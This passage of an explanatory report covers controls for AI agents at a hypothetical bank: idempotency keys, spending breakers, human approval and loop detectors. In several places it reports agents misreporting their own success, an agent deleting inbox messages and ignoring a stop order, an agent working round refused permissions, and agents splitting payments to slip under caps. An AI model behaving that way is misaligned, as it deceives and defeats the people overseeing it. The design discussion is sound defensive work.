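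Waiting before checking whether a request went through helps if the maximum delay is short. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking executed the request exactly once in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%. A halted bank can wait longer than a working agent can, but it should ask each payment provider for the longest time a request can stay pending, and treat a missing record as proof of non-payment only after that time has passed.

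*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists what can settle an unknown outcome: a lasting acknowledgement, a way to query the status, a request that is safe to repeat, or a reversal that itself establishes what happened. A payment tool that offers none of these is a poor choice for an agent. The agent's own report can't replace them, because agents in Li's trials reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something.

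### An invoice marked paid without a confirmation

At 2 p.m., an agent at the invented bank marks the £4,800 invoice as paid and requests the payment. The request passes through the gateway one second before the halt closes it. The payments system sends the money a few seconds later, but its confirmation never reaches the accounts. The accounts now show a paid invoice with no payment reference, and the job is still in the task queue.

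Staff preparing to restart the agents could make either of two mistakes. They could trust the invoice's paid mark and delete the job. The supplier has its money this time, but it would never have been paid if the gateway had closed two seconds earlier. Staff could also distrust the mark, reset the invoice to unpaid and release the job, in which case another agent would send the supplier a second £4,800.

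An idempotency key removes the need to guess whether the first payment request arrived. It is a label on a request that lets the receiver recognise a repeat. The bank's software creates the key, such as "invoice 7041, payment 1", when the job enters the queue, and the gateway attaches it to every payment request for that job. After the restart, the second request carries the same key as the first. If the payments system finds the key in its records, it returns the original confirmation and sends no more money. If the first request never arrived, the system finds no matching key and pays the supplier the £4,800 once.

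In Li's trials, making keys available for all actions that needed them reduced the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late-arriving requests that agents repeated under the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second.

### Who should create the key, and how long it lasts

Some language models are unreliable at reusing keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with a valid key and a spare. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time. A bank can avoid depending on the wording or the model by having ordinary software choose the key.

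That software must also choose a suitable key. A key built only from the supplier's name and the amount would block the second of two genuine £5,000 invoices from the same supplier. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found the same problem in a study of 30 cases in which an agent did harm while recovering from a failed step. Keys based on the contents of each request would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the cases. But across the sample, they would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 cases. Using the invoice number as the key avoids most of this problem, provided each instalment has its own number.

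Receiving systems also recognise keys for only a limited time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If the hypothetical bank halted its agents at 5 p.m. on Friday and restarted them at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later, a payments system with that setting would treat a repeated request as a new payment. Before releasing any unconfirmed job, the bank should check whether the halt lasted longer than the receiving system recognises keys.

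Some payment interfaces don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a protocol that requires one in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional for agents' tool calls. Without the key, a repeated request can repeat both the payment and the order. The bank's gateway should refuse any payment request that lacks a key.

Reusing a key doesn't correct a payment that was wrong in the first place. Suppose the halt followed a fault in the supplier directory. If an unconfirmed request had failed, repeating it would send the money to the wrong account. Changing the account number under the same key may not work either. Under the rules of the payments company Stripe, which Li's simulation copied, the receiver rejects a repeated key with different details. The bank must first find out what happened to the original payment, then issue a corrected one under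 a new key.

### Completing or reversing a sequence

Paying an invoice may take four steps: reserving the money in a department's budget, marking the invoice as paid, sending the payment and emailing the supplier. If the halt comes after a correct payment but before the email, the bank should still send the email. If it comes just before the payment and the bank no longer wants to pay, software can mark the invoice as unpaid and then release the budget. These new actions that offset earlier ones are called compensating transactions, and they normally run in the reverse order of the original steps.

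Not every step can be undone. *Atomix* (2026) describes a travel booking in which the customer can get a refund on a flight reservation and cancel a hotel for a fee, but nobody can unsend the confirmation email. An instant payment is also hard to reverse. The money reaches the recipient's account within seconds, and the sending bank has no general right to take it back. It can ask the recipient's bank for help, but the recipient may refuse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

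Compensating too early can do new harm. If the bank doesn't know whether the £4,800 arrived and asks the supplier to return it, the supplier may send back money it never received. A refund may also not undo everything, since a supplier that shipped goods because of the first payment won't get them back by returning the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents have worked on the same records, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. If two agents reserved money from the same budget, restoring it to its level before the first agent acted would erase the second agent's reservation.

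People or fixed software should settle the work that a halt interrupts, not the agents themselves. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. In an estimated 25% of confirmed cases, the agent's recovery left lasting harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The others deleted a user's data or took a wrong new action, harms that an idempotency key would often miss. The runs used simulated applications, mostly for shopping, and the failures were coding errors, so the rate at a bank could be quite different.

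### Reaching the safe state

The invented bank can check its progress by counting jobs. Its snapshot lists 6,080, of which 6,000 are waiting, 40 are half-prepared and 40 have unconfirmed payments. Staff hold the first 6,040 and reverse or complete any steps agents had already taken on the half-prepared ones. The payments system confirms 36 of the other 40. It still has no record of three after the longest pending time, so staff hold those jobs too. If the total no longer comes to 6,080, a job has gone missing or some program is still working.

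That leaves one payment whose outcome is unknown. Until the payment provider confirms whether it went through, the bank has not reached a safe state, even though every agent has stopped. The bank should remove the job from the queue so that no agent can pick it up when work resumes, and assign it to a named employee, along with its saved records and key.

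## Breakers for high-cost actions by a single agent

The hypothetical bank had to account for 6,080 jobs after its global halt. When a single agent is at fault, a per-agent breaker avoids most of that work. Before building one, the bank has to decide which actions count as high-cost.

### Ranking tools by the harm they can do

An action can be harmful without moving any money, like the request that deleted PocketOS's database. Besides the amount of money involved, a bank should consider whether anyone can undo the action, how many customers it affects, and whether it has legal effect, as refusing a loan does.

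Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses similar measures, grading agents by the stakes and reversibility of their actions and by what their design allows, such as choosing their own tools. It counts financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A bank needs finer grades of reversibility, because it can usually cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow but not one that has already arrived.

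The invented bank could grade each tool low, medium or high on all four measures and take the highest grade as the tool's rank. An average would hide the danger of a tool that moves no money but can delete every supplier's record.

| Tool | Money | Can staff undo it? | Who is affected | Legal effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a supplier payment | Up to £25,000 | Only if the recipient cooperates | One supplier | Settles a debt | High |
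| Change a supplier's account number | None directly | Yes, until the next payment | One supplier | Little | High |
| Delete supplier records | None directly | Only from a backup | Every supplier | May breach record-keeping duties | High |
| Refuse a loan application | Little | Yes, but the applicant may have lost a purchase | One customer | Affects the customer's rights | High |
| Email customers | None | No | One customer or all of them | May disclose personal data | Medium for one, high for many |
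| Read exchange rates | None | Nothing to undo | Nobody | None | Low |

Changing a supplier's account number ranks high because every later payment to them goes to the new account. The email tool has two ranks because the harm depends on the recipients. The gateway therefore has to read each call's inputs as well as the tool's name.

A bank can have its own staff rank the few dozen tools that matter, rather than a language model, and repeat the exercise when a tool changes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. If a user had banned a category of action, the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools in that category. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so the error rate on an ordinary set may be lower.

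Some actions need limits in units other than pounds. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes budgets with separate amounts for money, disclosures and numbers of actions, which cannot be exchanged for one another without permission. The invented bank could let an agent email up to 50 customers an hour but delete no records. Spending little money that day would not entitle the agent to email more people.

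### What each limit catches

The gateway can apply four controls to a high-ranking tool.

| Control | Example at the invented bank | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one action | £25,000 a payment | One payment that is far too large | Any number of smaller payments |
| Total over a period | £100,000 a minute for each agent | Several large payments close together | A single wrong payment, or a loss that builds up slowly |
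| Limit on rate | 6 payments a minute for each agent | An agent that suddenly works much faster | Large payments at an ordinary pace |
| Human approval | A person confirms any payment above £10,000 | Mistakes that a careful reader can see in the request | Smaller payments, and mistakes that the request does not reveal |

The gateway should add up the payments from the last 60 seconds each time a request arrives. If it instead restarts the total at the beginning of each clock minute, an agent can make three payments of £25,000 in the last half of one minute and three more in the first half of the next. The agent has then released £150,000 in under a minute, though neither clock minute's total exceeds £75,000. With a rolling 60-second total, the gateway refuses the fifth payment.

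A per-minute limit also allows a large total over a day. An agent that releases £90,000 every minute never trips the breaker but sends out £5.4 million in an hour. Each of the forty payment agents normally handles about 500 invoices a day, worth £2.5 million in total. With a second limit of £3 million a day, the gateway would stop the agent after about 33 minutes.

Slowing an agent down is sometimes better than stopping it. AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends throttling for sustained heavy use and a cutoff for a runaway session. That guidance is about computing bills, but the distinction also applies to payments. At month-end, when many genuine invoices fall due, the bank might halve an agent's payment rate as it approaches its daily limit, to give staff time to check the payments. If the agent is paying the wrong people, a cutoff is better, because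 throttling only spreads the same loss over a longer time.

### Changing the software breaker for agents

Nygard's software breaker opens after repeated failed calls and later makes a trial call to see whether it can close again. For an agent that moves money, the bank needs to change what trips the breaker, where it sits and how it resets.

An agent's harmful calls usually succeed, so the breaker should count harmful calls the agent attempts as well as calls that fail. For the agent that read £240 invoices as £24,000, the gateway has to check the fifth payment's amount before passing it on.

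The breaker also has to be outside the agent, like the bank's other stops. In an incident Yan describes, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

After a high-cost action trips the breaker, it should stay open until a person closes it. If it reset itself every minute, the agent with the decimal error could release another £96,000 after each reset. A trial payment would be a poor test of whether to close the breaker, because the payment system would process a wrong amount just as it would a right one.

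The bank must also decide how much to block when a breaker trips. If the breaker refuses only the call that tripped it, the agent is free to look for another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the intended boundary.

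A refused payment may still be legitimate. If a genuine invoice for £30,000 exceeds the cap, the gateway can send it to a clerk without disabling the agent. The breaker should trip when the agent's total would exceed its limit, or when the agent tries to make a refused payment another way. It should then block every tool that can change anything and hold the agent's unfinished jobs. If those jobs returned to the queue, another agent might read the same badly formatted invoices and make the same payments.

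### Reserving the money before it leaves

For each costly request, the gateway should take four steps:

1. **Price the action.** Work out the most it could cost. For a payment this is the amount; for an order to buy bonds at the market price, it is the highest price the bank would accept.
2. **Reserve the amount.** Add it to the agent's running total, provided the new total stays within the limit.
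3. **Permit or refuse.** Pass the call only if the reservation succeeded.
4. **Settle.** When the outcome is certain, replace the reserved amount with the actual cost, or release it if nothing happened.

The second step prevents simultaneous requests from together exceeding the limit, a failure that is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent has used £85,000 of its £100,000 limit and sends two requests for £15,000 at once, each handled by a different copy of the gateway. Both copies read a total of £85,000, add £15,000 and approve the payment because the result is within the limit. The true total is now £115,000, but if each copy then saves its own result, the record shows £100,000 and the breach goes undetected. Ten such requests at once would take the true total to £235,000.

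To prevent this, the bank needs to keep a single record of the total, and to check the limit and add the amount in one indivisible step. Whichever request arrives first raises the total to £100,000. The gateway then refuses the other because it would take the total over the limit.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, distinguishes a preflight check from a reservation. The check rejects a request that is too large but sets nothing aside, while a reservation holds the requested amount until settlement. Only the reservation protects against simultaneous requests. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses a similar sequence of quoting, binding and committing, with a single ledger so that two agents cannot both spend the same remaining amount. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the idea to the escrow method, a database technique published in 1986.

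Errors can also arise at settlement, when a gateway that has received no reply after 30 seconds might treat a payment as failed and release the reservation. Zhu and Wang give an example in which workers A and B each have permission for one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its request but the reply is lost, so the controlling software releases A's permission. B uses that permission for another payment, and then A's original payment completes, so three payments are made when only two were permitted.

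Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until reliable evidence shows whether it went through. If no evidence arrives, the budget permanently loses that amount. They tested the design with formal checks of small cases and with simulated crashes, but not in a working business. Their guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the gateway.

At the invented bank, a confirmed payment would drop out of the one-minute total after 60 seconds, while an unconfirmed one would keep counting. If the payment system stopped sending confirmations, an agent making average payments would reach its £100,000 limit after 20 of them, in a little over three minutes, and have to stop. This would be inconvenient if the payments were sound, but it would prevent the agent from sending more money while nobody knew what had happened to the last £100,000.

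A retry under the same idempotency key should use the existing reservation. If the amount or recipient changes, the gateway should treat the request as a new action and calculate its cost again.

The budget software can also have faults. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its allowance by giving another agent a negative one. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The developers fixed both faults in the next release. A bank should test its gateway with negative, zero and missing amounts. It should also check that refunds don't let an agent spend more than its limit.

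### Split payments and combined exposure

Suppose an agent has to settle a £60,000 invoice, but the gateway blocks the payment because it exceeds the £25,000 cap. The agent may try three payments of £20,000, which are each under the cap and together under the limit of £100,000 a minute. If payments above £10,000 need approval, six payments of £10,000 would avoid that too. This can happen without an attacker, because smaller payments achieve the agent's goal of settling the invoice.

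The gateway should therefore also keep totals for each invoice and recipient account, and apply the approval threshold to those totals. A second payment of £10,000 towards the same invoice would then need a person's approval. The account total would catch someone who submits ten false invoices for £9,000 each. Both totals must cover all agents, because several agents may each pay part of the same sum. Genuine instalments will sometimes push a total over the threshold, so a clerk should be able to register a payment plan in advance.

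An agent can also divide its work among helpers. If three helpers each received their own limit of £100,000 a minute, they and the agent could together release £400,000 a minute. *Concordat* subtracts each helper's allowance from that of the agent that started it. An agent that gave three helpers £25,000 each would keep £25,000, and the total would still be £100,000.

With a limit of £100,000 a minute each, the forty payment agents can together release £4 million a minute without tripping a breaker, more than three times their normal £1.2 million. The bank therefore also needs a shared limit, say £1.5 million a minute. If an attacker took over all forty agents and made them pay £25,000 at a time, they would reach the shared limit in 15 seconds. The breaker would then stop the whole payment line, and the bank would lose £1.5 million instead of £4 million. The shared limit would still not catch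 the corrupted supplier directory.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) states that the agents' combined use must not exceed the system's budget. It suggests dividing the budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by negotiation, and holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs. An equal division would suit the invented bank badly because each agent would get £37,500 a minute and could not make two £25,000 payments in that time, even if the other 39 were idle. A better design leaves each agent's limit at £100,000 and passes a payment only if there is room under both that limit and the combined one. The gateway should reserve the amount against both limits in one step, or release the first reservation if the second fails.

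Sharing a limit between regions is harder because, if the London and Dublin gateways lose contact, neither can track how much the other has spent. Zhu and Wang prove that both can safely continue only if each already has its own share of the limit. The bank might assign £900,000 a minute to London and £600,000 to Dublin. During a network fault, Dublin could refuse valid payments while London had not used its full share, but together they could not exceed £1.5 million a minute.

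### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

An error at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2022 shows how limits, warnings and human checks perform together. A person made the error using ordinary software, with no AI agent involved. The main accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms.

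On the morning of 2 May, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Another field on the screen should have shown the error. But a price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

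The system then produced 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. One of them was a $100 million limit on the basket's total value. Because of the missing prices, its warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

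The hard blocks cancelled every single-stock order worth more than $2 billion or exceeding 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders went ahead after the trader clicked OK in a final confirmation window that showed their combined value of about $196 billion.

Missing data and closed markets blocked another seven orders. The trading software then began selling the rest in small portions, to be spread over the day, and its automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10. By then, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, and a major European share index had briefly fallen by more than 4%. The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% reduction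 for settling. The PRA's penalty also covered weaknesses in the firm's trading controls going back to 2018.

Both regulators found that Citigroup's London desk lacked a hard block on the value of the whole basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. With that block, the system would have cancelled the entire basket. The existing blocks checked each stock separately, so the system removed 58 absurd orders but kept the other 291, even though the 58 were evidence that the rest were wrong too. An agent's breaker could fail in the same way if it refused one payment in a batch and released the rest.

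The overridden warnings did not stop any orders. Automatic controls kept most of the basket out of the market, and the software's selling in small portions also helped. The trader ended the incident by cancelling the basket, before the staff responsible for intervening had done so. A desk covering for colleagues on leave did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its email about the incident 20 minutes after the cancellation.

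Hard blocks have weaknesses too. A $4 billion block would have let through an order 60 times larger than the trader intended. People can also loosen or disable blocks. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, it raised that threshold to 15% and did not review it until after the error. On another of its systems, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. In 2021, a software bug switched off a block on duplicate orders, and the firm generated more than a million orders for one client's stock. No alert followed, because the disabled control also produced the alerts.

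### How much a person's approval adds

Human approval can fail to catch what the limits miss. The Citigroup trader had two chances to cancel the basket and used neither. Research on AI agents has found similar behaviour among reviewers, even when they see one request at a time.

Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions. Fatigue probably doesn't fully explain the misses, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. Several of the unwanted actions looked helpful, such as buying $12 of travel insurance.

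Another group in the study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. The participants were consumers supervising small purchases and messages, and payment clerks might do better. But a bank's policy could fail in the same way if it marks most actions "ask" and leaves the hard decisions to whoever is on shift.

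Fatigue also makes human approval less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. A blog post from Hyrax describes a more direct test, an Anthropic trial in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer caught 89%. Anthropic was promoting that reviewer as an alternative to manual approval, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

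People who tire of approving may also switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Users had allowed everything in advance in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do.

Better information helps approvers up to a point. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, using one of four screens. In one case, a user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied the raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send it. The tool, recipient and file name all looked acceptable, and only the file's history revealed the problem.

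| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last improvement, from the log to the combined statement, may be due to chance in a study of this size. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test without reviewers, Hossain and colleagues blocked actions using automatic checks of each file's history, and the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

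Approval therefore works best when few requests need it and the approver cannot override a hard limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the rules in a fixed order: refuse what is forbidden, allow what is low-risk, and ask a person only about the rest. At the invented bank, the gateway would refuse any payment above £25,000 even if someone approved it, allow most payments up to £10,000, and send those between £10,000 and £25,000 to a person. If the agent worked at full speed, 1% of its payments needed approval, and each approval took 33 seconds, two people could keep up, though with little time for breaks.

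The approval screen should show the original invoice, the exact amount and account, where the account number came from, how much the bank has already paid that supplier, and whether staff can recover the money. The approval should cover only that payment, so the agent cannot change the account afterwards. The gateway should keep the money reserved while the request waits. If nobody answers within, say, an hour, the gateway should cancel the request and release the money, which is safe because the payment never left the gateway.

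Like the FSB's June draft, JPMorgan Chase recommends checking for reviewers who approve everything. A high approval rate may only mean that the agents are working well, so the bank should occasionally add a fake request that contains an obvious error and that the payment system cannot execute, then check whether the reviewer rejects it.

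## Breakers for repetitive behaviour

A spending total for each invoice would stop the invented bank from paying £5,000 ten times, because the third payment would take the total above £10,000 and need a person's approval. It would not stop an agent from searching all night for a missing payment or emailing a supplier forty times about one invoice, because those calls involve no payments. An objective-based breaker would stop both, because it trips when an agent repeats itself without making progress, whatever the calls cost.

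### How agents come to repeat themselves

Many loops begin with an error message that does not explain the error. A payments interface might return "request failed" both for a brief outage, when trying again would work, and for a closed account, when it never would. The agent cannot tell which has happened, so it tries again. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found a loop of this kind in a virtual assistant published by the chipmaker Nvidia. When the model returned an empty reply, the program added an instruction to "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt also lengthened the text that the model had to process.

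Agents also repeat steps when they lose the record of them. A model's only record of its earlier steps is the text the program gives it. When that text grows too long, the program usually replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out something the agent has already done. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect at 300 points in the work of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model repeated its latest completed call 3.3% of the time when the call was on record and 48.8% of the time when the record was deleted.

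Two agents can pass a job back and forth without finishing it. Suppose a payment agent at the invented bank sends back any invoice without a tax number to a checking agent. The checking agent finds that the supplier of one such invoice is exempt, marks the invoice as complete and returns it. The invoice still has no tax number, so the payment agent sends it back again. Both agents are following their instructions, as in Deloitte's hypothetical case of the reconciliation and settlement agents, but the supplier never gets paid.

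Some goals are impossible to meet. An agent told to find a customer's £5,000 payment will not find it if another bank deducted a £15 fee on the way and only £4,985 arrived. Unless it has been told when to give up, the agent may keep trying new searches. An agent may also keep going after it has finished its task. The model behind *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing genetic data, tended to repeat a tool call instead of stopping when the task was complete.

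### How often agents loop

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known classification of these failures. It sorts the failures in 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, using models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. Repeating completed steps was the most common type, at 15.7% of failures. Not recognising when to stop made up another 12.4%, and losing the conversation history 2.8%. These are shares of the failures found, so they do not measure how likely a run is to loop. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

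Chen and colleagues measured how often newer models loop. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call with the same inputs and got the same result. Their main test used 300 programming problems that an agent can solve only through a series of tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history and in 57.3% when the program summarised the history. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 34.0% and 47.1%.

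With summaries switched on, every model in the table below failed more often in runs that contained a loop.

| Model | Failure rate in runs with a loop | Failure rate in runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

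The loops may not have caused the failures, since a hard problem could cause both. The programs also began summarising very early, after roughly 3,000 words for the Qwen models and 1,000 for Gemini. A bank's agents could probably handle much more text before summarising, and so might loop less.

A breaker that tripped at the first repeat would interrupt many runs that were going to succeed. More than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs still succeeded. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) tested agents that investigate computer outages and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in well over half of both its successful and its failed runs. It also found that about 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls duplicated an earlier call, and most of those duplicates re-ran a failed call without correcting it.

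Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops, rather than examining the programs' runs. They confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, in 47 projects (0.7%). Retries accounted for 17 of the loops, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents for 14. The low percentage is only mildly reassuring, because the search excluded agents that stay within a limit but make no progress. None of these studies tested agents working in a bank.

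### Why the count belongs to the objective

Suppose the invented bank allowed each agent five attempts at an invoice and kept the count inside the agent's program. A restart would wipe the count. If the program counted only identical calls, a reworded request would start a new count. If the job went back to the queue or to a helper, the next agent would start from zero. Together, the forty payment agents could make 200 attempts at one invoice without any of them exceeding its limit.

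The bank can prevent this by giving each objective an identifier, such as "settle invoice 7041", and keeping a single count for it at the gateway. The identifier needs four rules:

- Ordinary software creates it from the business record when the job enters the queue. If the same invoice arrives by email and through a website, both jobs get the same identifier.
- It stays with the job through retries, restarts and transfers between agents, and each transfer counts as a call. The gateway takes it from the job's session, not from text the model writes, so the model cannot change it.
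- A delegated task inherits it. If an agent asks a helper to check the supplier's tax status, the helper's calls count towards settling invoice 7041.
- The gateway refuses any call that would change something if the call has no identifier.

The inheritance rule stops an agent from resetting its own count by creating a new job called "investigate invoice 7041". Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that companies that write agent software set default budgets and carry them along the whole path by which work can return to a model or an agent. JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping records of how authority passes from one agent to another. A bank that does so already has much of the information it needs to apply the inheritance rule.

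An idempotency key covers only one payment. Settling an invoice may take several payments, a dozen searches and a few emails, all under one objective identifier.

Some goals, such as "reduce complaints", have no record to attach an identifier to. An agent given such a goal could repeat itself for weeks without any system showing whether it had finished. The bank should divide the goal into numbered cases, each with an outcome that staff can check.

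### Detectors, from cheapest to most expensive

The simplest detector is a step cap, which stops work after a fixed number of calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 50 steps per task as an example, and the sample code in Ugbomeh's *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (2026) allows 25 tool calls. A cap eventually ends every loop, but it misses any loop shorter than the cap and cuts off long jobs that are going well.

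Next comes a check for identical calls. Software turns each call's tool name and inputs into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of recent calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines a loop as two calls, *i* and a later *j*, for which

hash(*i*) = hash(*j*) and *j* − *i* ≤ *W*

where *W* is how many calls back the software looks. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) looks back 20 calls and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after agents kept trying to read a file that did not exist, a pattern that their existing step limits were too coarse to catch.

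*Agent Circuit Breakers*, a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends that the check ignore trivial differences, such as an extra space or inputs in another order. It also recommends comparing results, because an agent that asks every hour whether a payment has arrived may get a new answer each time. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, treats an agent as stuck only when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Even with these refinements, the check misses an agent that changes its search slightly each time.

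Text similarity is meant to catch those small changes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) classes an agent's reasoning as stagnant when consecutive steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. This measure divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Applied to a bank's tool calls, it can give the wrong answer. Take these three requests:

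- "Find the payment for invoice 3310 from Hartley Ltd"
- "Find the payment for invoice 3311 from Hartley Ltd"
- "Search transfers from Hartley Ltd that settle invoice 3310"

The first two share 8 of 10 words, a similarity of 80%, but concern different invoices. The first and third ask for the same thing, yet they share 5 of 13 words, or 38%. The measure works better on an agent's reasoning, or within a single objective, where the invoice number is always the same.

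A cycle detector compares the last two calls with the two before them, then the last three with the three before those, and so on. It catches an agent that alternates between two tools. If it covers every agent on the objective, it also catches the two agents that keep returning the invoice without a tax number. It misses cycles longer than those it checks for and, if it compares inputs as well as tool names, cycles whose inputs change each round. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* uses a simpler check that limits reversals. If an agent reverses its verdict on a component more than a set number of times, the software records the verdict as undecided and moves on. A bank could similarly count how often an invoice returns to a stage it has already left.

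The detector that takes the most work to set up measures progress in the business record. It counts the agent's calls since the record last moved closer to the goal, for example since the number of unmatched payments last fell. The bank has to define progress for each type of objective and connect the gateway to the systems that record it, but the detector can then catch a loop even when the agent never repeats a call.

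tianpan.co suggests a simpler version, in which the agent states every few steps what it has achieved and what remains. But agents' reports on their own work are unreliable, as Li's trials of duplicated actions showed. The bank should instead use a record that the agent cannot write to, such as the payments system's confirmation, rather than an invoice that the agent itself has marked as paid.

A stage should count as progress only the first time an invoice reaches it. Otherwise, two agents switching an invoice between "complete" and "incomplete" would appear to make progress forever. An agent can also shorten its list by passing every difficult payment to a clerk, so the bank should track those payments separately. No progress measure catches work that is finished but wrong, such as payments based on a corrupt supplier directory.

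### Three thousand good calls and forty bad ones

Two of the invented bank's agents match incoming payments to invoices the bank has sent to business customers. The first has 1,500 payments to match. For each one, it looks up the invoice and then records the match, so it makes 3,000 very similar calls. The number of unmatched payments falls after every second call.

The second agent is looking for a £5,000 payment from Hartley Ltd for invoice 3310, but only £4,985 arrived. It tries different dates, spellings of the name and account numbers. After 40 calls, all different, it has found no match.

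| Detector | Agent with 3,000 calls | Agent with 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50 calls | Stops it after 25 matches | Misses it |
| Cap of 25 calls | Stops it after 12 matches | Stops it after 25 calls |
| Three identical calls | Lets it work | Misses it |
| Text similarity above 75% | Stops it almost at once | Misses it if the wording varies enough |
| Repeating cycle of tool names | Stops it, because it alternates between two tools | Stops it, because one search after another is also a repeating cycle |
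| Ten calls without progress | Lets it work | Trips after ten calls |

Any step cap high enough for the first agent to finish its work would also let the second make 3,000 useless searches. The cycle detector stops both agents because it compares only tool names. If it also compared inputs, it would let the first agent work but wouldn't stop the second.

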